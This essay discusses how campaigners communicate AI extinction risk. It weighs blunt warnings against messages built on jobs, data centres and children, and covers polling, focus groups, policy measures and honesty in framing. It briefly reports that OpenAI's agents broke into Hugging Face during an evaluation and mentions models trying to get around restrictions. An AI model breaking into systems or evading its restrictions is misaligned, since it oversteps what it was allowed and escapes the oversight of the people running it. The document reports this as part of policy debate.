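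Speakers can be blunt in Soares's sense and still be polite. They can tell a senator what the evidence seems to show, add that the senator needn't agree, and offer to work together on other things. One reader objected to his advice to present the danger as obvious, because listeners who don't find it obvious may feel that the speaker takes them for idiots. The reader preferred to state the concern plainly while signalling which parts are harder to accept. For example, it is easier to persuade people that AI will matter enormously than that it might want to take what belongs to us. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners believe, and said he wasn't asking anyone to feign certainty.

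ControlAI, a British campaign group, briefs members of Parliament on the risk of extinction and asks them to support its campaign publicly. A public signature is better evidence of support than private praise, because a politician who signs risks ridicule. But lawmakers who accept a briefing may be more sympathetic than those who refuse, so we can't infer from the share who sign how Parliament as a whole would respond, or whether a briefing about jobs would have persuaded more of those who attended.

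### Starting from jobs and children

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues the opposite. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men, some with signs that outsiders would have struggled to understand. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that talk of extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, but that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres might. He thinks these issues all stem from executives and investors gathering enormous power without answering to anyone.

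John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction from AI, imagines a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, a teenager spends hours with ChatGPT, and an older child is thinking of leaving college for construction work. Sherman would talk to them about all of this. He says extinction is his main concern, but that campaigners have to approach it through other issues.

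Concern about jobs may be harder to turn into political pressure than these campaigners expect. Although the jobs message did best in the message test, people in Seismic's focus groups rarely linked the risk to their own jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The Argument's polling found that, for most industries, voters opposed a ban on automation. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing.

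Seismic also sorted its respondents into 20 groups by their attitudes and singled out five as ready to act. These five were more worried about AI, or more exposed to it at work, and also more inclined to civic action. One group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", use AI a lot, go to protests and worry about their jobs. The groups are useful for deciding whom to approach, but Seismic chose them partly because they were already politically active, so their activity is not evidence that messages about jobs mobilise people.

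Transformer's reporter also cites an act of violence in arguing for a broad movement. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a young man who had reportedly written about extinction from AI. The reporter suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm without giving people an organised way to respond. One attack can't show that, and the reporter also notes that decades of warnings about climate change haven't led to the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people.

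A third approach combines the two messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups the firm held in July and August 2026. In a dial test, listeners turn a dial to show how they feel from moment to moment. Engagious reports that one sequence worked with men and women, and with conservatives and liberals. It starts with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moves to the attack on Hugging Face, and then to future catastrophes.

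Job losses are not evidence that AI might escape human control, so a speaker who moves straight from jobs to extinction is relying on a general feeling that AI is bad. The attack, the middle step in this sequence, is at least relevant to the claim about control. Focus groups are small, however, and a good reaction in one doesn't show what people will remember or do.

### Whether support carries over

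Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer he fears that a popular movement would drop extinction, the concern he thinks should be central to it. Popular measures, such as a halt to new data centres, may also be poor policy. His fear reverses the distraction argument, since present harms would crowd out the future one. Transformer answers that extinction is already last on the public's list of AI concerns, so people worried about it may need allies to be heard at all. That answer relies on Seismic's research, and if it refers to the message test, it treats a low ranking among slogans as a lack of concern.

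Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to independent audits, testing before release and protection for whistleblowers, which governments could later use against larger risks. They compare this with the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They admit that a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots. How far support carries over to larger risks depends on the measure.

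| Measure | What it could do about jobs or children | What it could do about a loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits for chatbots | Keep some children away from harmful conversations | Almost nothing |
| A halt to new data centres | Spare the people who live nearby | Slow down training, unless companies build elsewhere |
| Liability for harm | Compensate families and encourage caution | Encourage caution, but nobody can sue after a permanent loss of control |
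| Testing before release | Find products that endanger users | Help only if testers also look for dangerous abilities |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Reveal harm that a company has hidden | Reveal dangerous systems inside a company |
| Limits on training the most capable systems | Very little at first | Address the danger directly, if governments can enforce them |

People with different worries about AI could agree most easily on testing, but they may have different tests in mind. Checking how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager won't show whether the same model would try to get around its restrictions. Testing before release also comes too late for some dangers, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

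Leicht's objection is therefore strongest against campaigns that ask only for narrow measures, and weaker against those that ask for whistleblower protection or broad testing. But even a broad law could disappoint its supporters. People who back an AI regulator to protect their children may object if it spends its budget on superintelligence, and politicians will notice their objections.

### When adapting a message misleads

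Every speaker leaves something out, and choosing a subject that matters to the audience isn't dishonest. A campaigner who worries about both chatbots and extinction can talk to a parents' group about chatbots without deceiving anybody. Soares describes a worse case, in which a person who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger tells an official only that everyone can agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make biological weapons. The sentence is true, but it misleads the official about what the speaker fears and why the speaker wants a law.

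Whether such a sentence misleads can depend on who says it. Soares also thinks it does damage when people who believe the danger is substantial say that even a very small chance deserves attention because the consequences would be so large. One of his readers added that people have learned to ignore appeals to tiny chances of enormous harm. But another pointed out that some informed sceptics put the risk at about 1 per cent. Those sceptics could honestly say the same thing.

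A fair test is whether supporters would still sign if they knew the campaigner's main reason and what the measure would do. Sherman's side roads pass if he tells the family in Ohio where those roads lead. A campaign would fail if it collected signatures for child safety and then presented them to a government as support for a ban on superintelligence.

True stories can also mislead people about how often something happens. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that people judge an event to be more common when they can easily recall an example, so reports of a teenager's suicide may make such deaths seem more frequent than they are. They then recommend vivid stories of present harm to raise salience, regardless of how common the harm is. A campaigner could tell such a story honestly by adding how rare or uncertain the harm is, though the story would probably be somewhat less persuasive.

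Blunt messages need the same care. Soares suggests asking dismissive listeners what they know that Nobel laureates, laboratory heads and the most cited researchers don't. This is a reasonable reply to someone who calls the risk fringe. But the same appeal to authority doesn't support one of his examples of plain speech, telling people that AI is their most likely cause of death. The median researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 per cent. A speaker who believes the stronger claim can honestly say so, as long as listeners also learn that most researchers don't share it.
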